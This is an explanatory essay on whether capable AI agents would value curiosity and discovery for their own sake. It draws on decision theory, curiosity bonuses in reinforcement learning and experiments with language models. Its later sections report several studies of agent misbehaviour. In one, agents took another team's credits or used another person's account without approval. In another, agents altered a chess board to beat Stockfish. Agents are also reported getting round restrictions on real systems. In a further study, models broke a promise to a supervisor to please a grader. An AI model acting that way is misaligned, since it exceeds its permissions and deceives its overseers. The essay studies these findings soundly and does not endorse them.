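### Agents that have to try everything

An agent that explores sensibly can still settle permanently on the wrong option. For example, the best lever may give rewards at random and happen to give few early on, and the agent may never try it again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents designed to avoid this. These agents are *asymptotically optimal*. In the strong version, this means that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as any agent could from the same position.

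This guarantee is dangerous. However often the agent has tried something, there is a possible world exactly like its own except that one more attempt would bring the highest possible reward forever. To do well in that world, it has to make the attempt. This is true after every failure, so the agent must keep trying everything forever. If one of those things has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, such an agent either destroys itself or becomes "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real world never offers near-maximum rewards forever, since an agent that found them could stop exploring.

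The guarantee covers only what an agent does from the situation it is already in. An agent stuck in a trap still satisfies the guarantee, because nothing else could do better from there.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

An agent that simply maximises expected reward by its own beliefs would make the same choice. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the action gives nothing on step 100, the agent becomes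 about 99% sure that it never will. Trying it again would then lower the expected reward to at most 0.46, so the agent stops. Hutter's AIXI may stop exploring for the same reason.

Endless exploration, then, comes from a designer's demand that the agent succeed in every possible world. An agent that only wants to do well at its own goal does not need it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more, and less often over time. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, but it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

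### Information with no foreseeable use

The discussion so far assumes that the agent can list what it might find. But an agent can't anticipate many valuable discoveries, and it would miss them if it investigated only what it could already see a use for. This is the best argument that a capable agent needs more than the value of information to guide what it investigates.

Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, separates learning which possibility is true from learning that a possibility exists. Suppose a stallholder has never considered rain, although it rains on half of all days in her town. She stocks only for sunshine and earns 10 on dry days and nothing on wet ones, or 5 on average. Once she realises that it can rain, she carries a mixture that earns 7 in any weather. With a reliable forecast every morning, she would earn 10 every day. Becoming aware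 of rain is therefore worth 2 to her, and the forecast is worth a further 3. If the mixture earned 9, awareness would be worth 4 and the forecast 1. Quiggin proves that the two values add up to the same total, here 5, however much the mixture earns. But the stallholder could not have calculated the value of awareness beforehand, because the calculation includes rain, which she had never considered.

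Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate halting the race to superintelligence, reply that an agent can learn which kinds of inquiry tend to be useful. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt for no reason and finds treasure. A person might do this out of curiosity. An agent without that feeling could notice that odd things have sometimes turned out to matter. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom, but digging up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort.

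The policy needs only ordinary arithmetic. If one odd patch in 200 has held something worth 300, an odd patch is worth 1.5 on average. The agent should dig if digging costs 1 and walk on if it costs 2, even without knowing what any particular patch contains.

Grant and Quiggin (2012) give this kind of reasoning a formal basis in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*. In the standard models of belief they examine, a player can't believe that there is something it is unaware of. But it can remember past surprises and see that other players are unaware of things it knows, and both are grounds for expecting more surprises.

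Grant and Quiggin apply the idea to research funding. A manager can pay for a development project with well-understood results, whose value we can set at zero, or for one of three research projects that look worse by 2, 4 and 7. If she considers only what she can foresee, she should never fund research. Under Grant and Quiggin's rule, she sets a research budget, say 3, and funds the best-looking research project unless it looks worse than development by more than the budget. Here, she funds the project that looks worse by 2. The rule is worth following if unforeseen discoveries are worth more than 3 on average and if the projects that look better also tend to produce better surprises. She can't check either condition from what she knows about the projects, but the record of earlier research may support them.

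The same reasoning can lead an agent to leave something alone. Grant and Quiggin argue that where most past surprises have been unpleasant, it can make sense to prefer the option whose consequences are well understood. They see this as a defence of the precautionary principle in environmental policy.

Learning from past cases works badly when finds are very rare and very valuable. Suppose one patch in 10,000 contains something worth a million, so the average patch is worth 100. An agent that has dug up 1,000 patches has a 90% chance of having found nothing, and might reasonably conclude from this that digging is a waste of time. An inborn urge to dig could serve it better, because natural selection has in effect drawn on the experience of millions of ancestors. An agent that can read could also learn from other people's records of their discoveries. The problem is worst for an agent with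 little experience in a world unlike any that others have described.

### How far the convergence goes

When agents have unrelated goals, their interests overlap most on facts about the means they share. The chess robot and the pi calculator would both benefit from knowing when the power might fail, where to find cheaper computers and who might switch them off, but only the robot would find a study of chess openings useful. Agents therefore converge on information partly because they converge on resources and survival, and agents that need different resources will study different things.

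Each agent should also stop seeking information at some point, unless its world keeps changing and makes old knowledge unreliable. Skyrms notes that an agent that accepts every offer of free information will never act if there is always more available and it can always postpone its decision. Good's theorem compares choosing now with looking once and then choosing, so it can't justify putting off the choice forever.

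Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It might use up one of its billion galaxies over a million years, trying every plausible cheesecake once. It would also investigate any technology that might help. Once it expected almost no further improvement, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that one until the end of time.

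## Would a capable agent come to value discovery for its own sake?

An agent that seeks information only because it is useful can still look curious. In a 2023 blog post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares points out that people use "curiosity" for useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense, for the drive that evolution gave us to produce those behaviours, and for the way we care about discovery as an end in itself. He expects a capable AI to show the behaviours, but denies that this tells us whether it will have the drive or care about discovery in itself.

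Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument at greater length in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*.

### Delight in opening car doors

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that curiosity does an essential job. An agent has to investigate what it doesn't understand in order to predict and influence the world, and one that never did so might die because of some fact it had not learned. But they argue that an agent can do the same job without curiosity, by calculating the value of information and learning from past surprises when to look into things with no obvious use. They therefore call it a false dilemma to say that a superintelligence without curiosity would have to give itself some.

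An agent that already seeks discoveries when they serve its goals has no reason to add a drive to seek them for their own sake. People open car doors to get in and drive to the shops. A drug that made opening car doors delightful would not make anyone better at shopping, and someone addicted to the feeling might keep opening and closing the door instead of going. A chess player protects pawns when that helps to win, and would probably play worse with a sentimental attachment to them.

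Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity works especially well. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor caused lightning, while the far more useful physics of lightning often bores students. Evolution shaped our sense of wonder long before science existed and has had no time to adjust it. An agent that calculated what was worth investigating would not spend hours on puzzle games, and it could change what it investigated as soon as it noticed which answers were useful.

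This is a good argument that intelligence doesn't require a curiosity drive, but capable agents might still acquire one before they can do the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may end up with some instrumental strategies mixed into their final values, as humans did. In a footnote, they add that an AI whose early training rewarded random exploration might develop its own instincts about information, though probably not ones that resemble ours. They still think a superintelligence will most likely rely on plain calculation, and they are more confident of the narrower claim that AIs won't care about human-like curiosity.

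The answer depends a lot on where an agent's motives come from. Designers can write a curiosity drive into an agent, selection or training can produce one that nobody planned, or an agent can add one to itself.

### Would an agent make itself curious?

The argument works best against the idea that an agent would change its own values. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. When someone suggests that it rewrite itself to value happiness, it declines because its future self would be content but would make fewer cubes. The pi calculator should refuse to become a counter of sand for the same reason.

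The same goes for curiosity. Suppose the AI spends 100 hours on research that helps it make cubes and 900 hours making them. If a curiosity drive diverted 50 of those 900 hours to research that didn't help, the AI would make about 5.6% fewer cubes. Southan, Ward and Semler object that rationality doesn't oblige an agent to keep its goals. That would permit the AI to become curious, but it gives the AI no reason to.

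A better objection is that calculation takes time and computing power. Suppose an agent comes across 100 odd things. Ten of them are worth 20 units each, the rest are worthless, and investigating any of them uses resources worth 1 unit. Investigating all of them nets 200 − 100 = 100. If the agent can work out in advance which ten are valuable, using 0.5 units for each of the 100, it nets 200 − 50 − 10 = 140. But if working it out takes 2 units for each, the agent nets 200 − 200 − 10 = −10, and would do much better to investigate everything without calculating first.

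This shows only that the agent needs a rule of thumb. It can follow the rule "investigate anything odd", and drop it when that stops being useful, without valuing discovery for its own sake. An agent might want to value discovery itself if it couldn't trust itself to stick to the rule, or if others could inspect its goals and would deal with it only if its curiosity were sincere, much as Bostrom's agent gains from really valuing promises. These cases are too unusual to make curiosity a convergent goal.

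Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent that is already curious might well replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This is hard to reconcile with the titanium cube example. An agent that values discovery for its own sake would expect to make fewer useless but delightful discoveries after the change, so it should refuse the change for the same reason that the cube-maker refuses happiness.

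They can avoid this problem because they distinguish a drive from whatever in the mind endorses it. People sometimes have drives they would rather not have. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the examples of alcoholics who take disulfiram and opioid addicts who take naltrexone, drugs that change how rewarding the addictive substance is. An agent could likewise change an unwanted pull toward novelty, but it would keep one it endorsed. Self-modification is therefore unlikely to create curiosity, or to remove it from an agent that values it.

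### Hungry rats and electrified grids

Natural selection has produced curiosity at least once. For much of the twentieth century, the psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory held that animals act to reduce needs such as hunger, thirst and pain, and find other things rewarding only through association with those needs. On this view, a rat explores because exploring has led to food before.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) summarises the findings that led most psychologists to reject this explanation. Under some conditions hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without reward. Learned associations also fade.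 A dog that runs to the sound of a tin opener will lose interest if the food stops coming, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal even when no food follows. Children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that it brings rewards.

These findings are good evidence that exploring is rewarding in itself for rats, monkeys and people, but weaker evidence that animals will give something up for information they can't use. A new space might contain food or a way out, and a monkey at a window might spot a rival. A stricter experiment would remove such uses, for example by making the animal give something up to learn whether the drink already on its way will be large or small.

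### A search for the best reward

Singh and colleagues wanted to know why evolution would reward anything besides survival and reproduction. They scored simulated agents on a measure of success they called *fitness*, then searched for the reward that led a learning agent to the highest fitness over its lifetime. The agent learned only from the reward and never saw its fitness.

In their first experiment, the agent lives on a grid of 36 cells with two boxes in the corners. A closed box contains food, but the agent has to eat it one step after opening the box or the food escapes. Fitness is the number of meals. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent can't gain any fitness during that time.

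The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, as expected, but it also gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for opening a box (−0.01) than for doing anything else (−0.05). Agents with this reward function played with the empty boxes, learned how to get to them, and were ready when the food appeared. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents left themselves too little time to eat.

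The second experiment produced a much larger effect. Three corridors join at one end, and a worm is hidden at the far end of one of them. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears in one of the other two. The agent can't see a worm until it is on top of it, and it plans as if what it can sense now were all it needed to know. The search could combine a reward for eating with a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently.

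| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best combination found | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that wandered at random. Its model led it to expect food where it had found food before, and it got stuck. The best combination of rewards gave nearly seven times as much weight to neglected actions as to eating, which kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor.

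The search was bound to find a reward at least as good as one for eating alone, since that was among the candidates. The more informative result is how much better the best reward did, and that depends on how limited the agent was. Moving from the end of one corridor to the end of another takes five or six steps. Without any reward for novelty, an agent that knew the layout and remembered where it had just looked would need about 8.7 steps per worm and could eat about 1,150 worms in the same time, roughly three times as many as the curious agent ate.

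Singh and colleagues describe compensating for an agent's limitations as a major function of such rewards, and they quote a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. In that argument, a creature that fully understood how the world works would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants, but one without that understanding does better if it also values things like food and sex.

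The search in these experiments could change what the agent found rewarding but could not give it a memory. Evolution can improve both rewards and memory, though a better brain takes longer to evolve and needs more food. Selection will therefore tend to produce curiosity in learners that live in a changing world and can't work out for themselves when exploring is worthwhile. The experiments give us much less reason to expect curiosity in a learner that can work this out.

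### Curiosity bonuses and the television problem

Designers have been writing curiosity into machines since at least 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own mistakes. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of the error:

bonus = difference between prediction and observation

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors gains nothing from a familiar corridor, so it goes where its predictions are poor. As it learns, its errors there shrink and it moves on.

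An agent whose reward equals its prediction error can get stuck watching something it can never learn to predict, which researchers call the *noisy-TV problem*. Suppose the agent's error in a new corridor is 8 on the first look and halves with each further look, while a television showing random static always gives an error of 7. By the second look, the corridor gives a reward of only 4, so the agent gets more reward from watching the television and can stay there forever.

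In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda and colleagues (2018) trained agents with no reward except a curiosity bonus, and the agents learned to play many Atari games. The researchers think this worked partly because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so seeking novelty often raises the score. But when curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, they learned to keep a rally going instead of trying to win. Learning slowed drastically when the researchers put a noisy television in a simulated maze, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. They add that even an orderly environment can cause this problem, because a poor learning algorithm or a view of only part of the scene can make it just as unpredictable to the agent.

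Schmidhuber had already suggested a remedy in 1991, which was to reward *learning progress*:

bonus = error before learning − error after learning

In the same example, the agent now gets a bonus of 4, then 2, then 1 in the corridor, and nothing from the television. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two bonuses on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells can be learned, and the other half show 200 random bits that change on every visit. No model can get its average error on the random half below about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, agents with the prediction-error bonus had an error of 7.11 on the *learnable* half, so they had learned practically nothing. Agents with the learning-progress bonus reduced that error to 2.94.

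Other designs change what the agent has to predict or what counts as new. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes several. In one, the agent predicts only the features of the scene that it can affect. In another, it predicts the output of a fixed, randomly chosen neural network, which it can learn to do for any scene it has seen often enough. Others estimate how many times the agent has been in similar situations and reward it more for the rare ones. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains RIDE, a method that rewards the agent for actions that greatly change its situation and reduces the reward when it keeps returning to the same place. Researchers have since returned to rewarding learning progress, now with larger networks, as in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025).

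None of these bonuses measures whether the knowledge is useful. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats a curiosity bonus as a rough estimate of the value of information, and television-watching as an agent exploiting an error in that estimate. Its example of a more robust bonus doesn't keep an agent watching a screen that flips between a few fixed pictures, but can still trap it in front of a screen with an endless supply of new ones. Rewarding learning progress has a similar weakness, because an agent can make real progress forever on something useless. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes imagines a curious machine that spends eternity finding deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds.

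Designers can add a curiosity bonus without changing what the agent ultimately aims at. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests rewarding the agent for the *change* in its prediction error from one moment to the next. If the error is 2 in the corridor and 7 at the television, the agent gains 5 by turning to the screen, gains nothing by continuing to watch, and loses 5 by turning away, so the rewards cancel over the whole visit. Researchers call this *potential-based shaping*, and it can speed up learning without changing the best policy.

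But Singh and colleagues point out that a bonus of this kind could not have helped their worm-hunting agent. The agent was already following the best policy it could find for its goal, given its faulty model, so it needed a lasting reward to make it act differently. Designers can use a bonus that cancels out, which leaves the agent's final goal unchanged but can't make up for a permanent limitation. If they use a lasting bonus to make up for the limitation, they risk the agent pursuing novelty when it is no use.

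### Does a learner need curiosity to get started?

Critics appear not to have published a reply to *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* itself. The best answer to its argument comes from a reader of Soares's post, who objected that a superintelligence may be able to produce curious behaviour by planning, but that this doesn't explain how it became superintelligent. The reader expects powerful minds to have curiosity drives by default, because these drives are so effective at helping a system improve itself through free play.

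Byrnes agrees about the early stages. A system that starts out knowing nothing about the world can't know that information is useful, so he thinks its designers will have to give it a curiosity drive or it won't work. He suspects they will also have to direct its attention, much as newborn babies seem to have an inbuilt tendency to look at faces. He thinks they could probably switch the curiosity drive off later. An AI that knows a lot and wants to invent a better solar cell would look for surprises because it had learned that they help. Byrnes is therefore close to Yudkowsky and Soares on the final state of such an AI.

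The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that machines need the drive even at the start. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, he argues that curiosity is useful only under certain conditions. The world must hold surprises the learner can use, and the learner must remember what it finds and live long enough for the benefit to make up for the effort of finding it. He compares curiosity with play. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can give it a copy of an adult cat's brain, whereas a robot cat could start with the skills of every robot cat before it.

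Machines that share what they learn can also divide up the exploring. Suppose one of 100 untried routes is a shortcut. A single animal might need 100 trips to find it, but 100 robots could each take a different route once, and then they would all know where the shortcut is. Branwen notes that the individual robots might look like the opposite of curious, since each would stick to its own hypothesis until it succeeded or failed.

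Machines can also learn from people's explorations. Language models acquire most of their general knowledge by predicting text that humans have written, and they don't choose what to read. This is strong evidence that a system can become capable without being curious. But Byrnes's claim is about systems that learn from scratch by acting, as animals do, and it remains plausible for them.

Designers can also train a capable system further by rewarding it for completing tasks. If agents that look around before they act tend to do better, training will spread that habit, as it spread the gathering of spare tools, but it won't necessarily determine why they look around. Suppose every training task contains something useful to find. An agent that investigates as a means to completing the task and an agent that loves investigating will behave alike and earn the same reward, so training won't favor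 either. If half the tasks have nothing to find and a strict time limit, the agent that loves investigating will lose reward on those. Training will then favor agents that first work out whether investigating will help, unless working this out takes too long, in which case it may favor the love of investigating.

Training could well lead some capable agents to value discovery for its own sake, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, but which ones do will depend on their tasks and limitations. Even a direct reward for novelty may not produce an agent that values novelty. Byrnes observes in *Reward Function Design* that many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though their brains would reward them for taking it. An agent that understood its own training might likewise not want to get hooked on a curiosity bonus, and so avoid a television showing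 random noise that would earn it one.

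## What do experiments with current AI systems show about these drives?

Most recent experiments on these drives use language models, often as agents that can run commands and edit files. The causes of a model's behavior are hard to identify because it learned from human writing, which includes many stories about power-hungry machines and inquisitive scientists. A model that takes extra resources or investigates something odd may be pursuing a goal, imitating its training text, or following a hint in the prompt. The most useful experiments vary one of these possible causes while holding the others fixed.

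### Taking another team's credits

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut. In one task, an agent's team is short of credits, and the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down as a result. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another task, the agent can submit a job before a deadline by using an account that isn't its own.

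Each model tried eight versions of every task three times, making 1,680 attempts in total. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. The table shows six of the eight versions.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved route works | 4 |
| Same, but the prompt calls the task critical | 4 |
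| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps with the task | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, approved route doesn't work | 37 |

The two versions that permit the shortcut are the most informative about motive. The agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. An agent that wanted credits or computing power for their own sake would have had a reason to take them in both versions. The difference is also hard to explain as imitation of power-hungry machines. It fits the instrumental claim, although the user supplied the goal.

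The agents' records fit this too. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 shortcuts were aimed at the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the approved route first. When that route didn't work in one attempt, GLM-5.1 scaled down, was still 500 credits short, and took 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The prompt also mattered. In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the approved route didn't work. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

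These results show that some agents will break a rule to get what a task requires. They don't show convergence, because each task had its own shortcut. To test for convergence, researchers would have to give agents with unrelated tasks access to the same spare resource and see whether they all took it. The tasks were also short, and agents with months of work ahead might have more reason to stock up on resources.

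Omohundro's chess robot has a modest real counterpart. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents playing against the powerful chess program Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them that they couldn't win by normal play. The prompt may therefore have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents got round restrictions on real systems, but these incidents had no comparison condition, so it is hard to tell why the agents did so.

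### Answers that sound power-seeking

Other tests are based on what models write. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 prompts about situations in which a model might, for example, copy itself, hack a computer or hide what it is doing. A second model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning.

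Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these prompts to follow one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The judge found instrumental reasoning in 25% of the model's answers after it learned from example answers, and in 38% after it learned which of two answers people prefer. The developers then rewarded it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. The rate rose to 46% early in this stage but fell to 12% by the end. Between the first measurement and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and 3 started. In a preliminary comparison, the rate for a larger model also fell, from 36% to 22%.

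This is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always produce more instrumental reasoning. But the height of the peak is uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there, compared with 88% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues also capped the length of the answers. Training on hard problems often makes models reason for longer, so some of the later answers may have been cut off before they reached anything the judge would count.

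The wording of the prompts explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, and correcting for harmful wording did not change the fall. But a model can write about copying itself because its training data includes stories in which machines do so, and it can stop writing about it without any change in its goals. The test therefore measures a tendency to produce certain text, and Alparslan and colleagues accept that a positive score doesn't show that the model has a matching goal.

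### Pleasing the grader

During training, a model may also learn to work out which answers its grader (the program that scores them) will reward. This is hard to detect because a model that tries to get a high score and one that tries to help the user behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while the company's leaders wanted honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

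The models came from an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early model's. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend for harmless habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and did not mention the grader, the effect changed little during training. The late model was therefore not just more easily swayed by documents in general.

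Imitation and prompting are unlikely explanations because the documents described what the grader rewarded but did not describe any model acting on it, and the prompt did not mention the grader's preferences. Soubki and colleagues would also expect this kind of growth in any habit that tends to accompany success.

The experiment doesn't settle whether the model seeks reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might instead seek the grader's approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification or keeping its options open. Only the second motive would be an example of instrumental convergence, but either could produce the numbers in the table. The evidence of growth also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. vigji's separate study of an Olmo model did not reproduce it.

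### Exploring too little

Good's theorem and the lever problems show when an ideal agent should gather information, but language models have often gathered too little. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on *bandits*, which are sets of levers with unknown payoffs. The only arrangement that produced satisfactory exploration combined GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning and a ready-made summary of past results.

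Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that language models settled too soon on the best option so far, repeated whichever action appeared most often in their recent history, and failed to act on knowledge they had. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more and act on their knowledge more often.

Later studies found similar problems in other tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple strategies that explore first and then exploit beat the language models on every task, no matter how many tries the models had. One task was to find the highest point of a hidden landscape by asking for the height at chosen places. The models often found a small hill early and spent most of their remaining tries around it.

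*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the levers' names also bias how models explore them, although a name need not reveal anything about the payoff. The researchers could not use the smallest models in their first trials because those models explored too little. Bandits with fixed payoffs are a narrow test, and *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) recommends changing the payoffs over time, which would give a model a reason to keep checking the levers.

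Games allow more open-ended exploration. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compared models with 29,493 people who had played Little Alchemy 2, where players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, so a player who combines things at random succeeds about once in 75 tries. Most of the models found fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found more. *Playing With AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT, when playing the text adventure Zork, kept returning to a mailbox it had already emptied. The researchers suggest it had lost track of events earlier in the conversation, which would be a problem of memory rather than motive.

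### The answer in the next file

Agents sometimes ignore something they have just seen, which a problem with memory can't explain. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) hid complete solutions in the computer systems where agents were working. In one set of everyday tasks, such as managing emails and calendars, the help page listed a command described as returning the full solution. The open model gpt-oss-120b saw this page in 97.5% of its attempts and used the command in 0.5%.

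The gap was smaller in a set of tasks done by typing commands. Three models saw a file containing the solution in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37% to 50%.

Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' reasoning after they saw a solution and didn't use it. It found no case in which an agent had rejected the solution as suspicious, and in most cases the agent never mentioned it, so honesty or fear of a trap probably doesn't explain the result. The agents were able to understand the solution, since they used it much more often when the researchers put it directly into the prompt.

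Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason raised the share of attempts in which it used the solution file from 11% to 37%. Adding a file-editing tool made agents less likely to examine a solution they had come across, perhaps because they went straight to editing. Prompts that told agents to explore also improved their results on the original tasks, which had no hidden solutions, so the agents had been missing useful information in ordinary work too. Engländer and colleagues tried three ways of training a model to investigate what it came across, and none worked.

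These results show that an agent can be good at writing code and still pass up helpful information it could get with almost no effort. This doesn't refute the argument that a fully capable agent would seek information, because these agents fall well short of the ideal reasoner in Good's theorem. The results do count against a strong curiosity drive in the models tested, since an agent that enjoyed investigating odd things would probably have opened the file. Many of the models in these exploration tests were small or are now dated, and o1's result in Little Alchemy 2 suggests that better reasoning can close much of the gap.

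### Exploration without a reward for exploring

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, asked whether an agent would learn to explore if its training rewarded only success. They expected this to require three conditions:

- The same situation comes up repeatedly, so that what the agent learns stays useful.
- The agent can remember earlier attempts.
- Training gives the agent credit for benefits that arrive in later attempts.

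Researchers adapted a small language model to play two games. In one, it chose among three levers, each with a fixed chance of giving a reward. In the other, it crossed a grid with holes in it and got a larger reward for reaching the goal quickly. After each attempt, the game had some chance of changing to new levers or a new grid. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a player who already knows the answers.

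| Average number of attempts before the game changes | Levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

Given an average of 30 attempts, the agent outscored two standard exploration strategies on the levers. On the grid, it visited many squares at first and later concentrated on routes to the goal. Memory mattered just as much. When Rentschler and Roberts cut the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 32, its score on the levers fell from 0.70 to −0.05. On the grid, where each attempt takes up more memory, a smaller cut, to 256 tokens, lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

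Credit for later attempts mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts expected. Without it, the agent did about as well on the levers, but its score on the grid fell to 0.41. They suspect that the agent's estimate of each lever's payoff shifts with small details of its history, almost as if it were drawing at random from the plausible payoffs. These estimates vary more when the agent has less data on a lever, so that lever will sometimes look best and the agent will try it. If they are right, the agent gathers information without aiming to, and its behaviour shows neither curiosity nor a calculation of the value of information.

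The scores measure success, which is only indirect evidence of exploration. When the game changes after every attempt, exploring is useless, and the two standard exploration strategies also scored close to zero. The agent's score in the bottom row of the table therefore can't show that it stopped exploring.

The agent also did not explore on its own during training. Rentschler and Roberts trained it on records of random actions and began each test by giving it more such records. Byrnes thinks a system that starts with no knowledge needs a curiosity drive. In this experiment, random actions took the place of that drive, and the agent started from a language model that already contained a great deal of knowledge.

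Rewarding only success doesn't always work either. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) found that agents trained to maximise their total reward over a series of attempts can fail to explore when exploring means giving up early reward. Its solution was to train one policy only to explore and another only to exploit.

### Who chooses the question?

AI systems can discover a lot in mathematics when people choose the questions. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

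To prove a theorem, a model has to decide which smaller questions to pursue, which is a sophisticated form of information-seeking. In these manuscripts, all of it served problems that people had assigned. The manuscripts are strong evidence that a model can make discoveries without choosing its own problems, but they don't show whether it would do any mathematics if nobody asked it to.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have concentrated on finding answers and neglected the other half of science, which is coming up with good questions. In well-known research systems such as AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist, people still define the problem, though the system may choose its own steps. Amayuelas and colleagues think AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions. It receives a set of data but no research goal. A language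 model estimates how likely a hypothesis is to be true before and after an experiment on the data, and the system favours lines of inquiry that change the estimate most. AutoDiscovery chooses what to investigate, but its preference for surprising results comes from a reward its designers built in.

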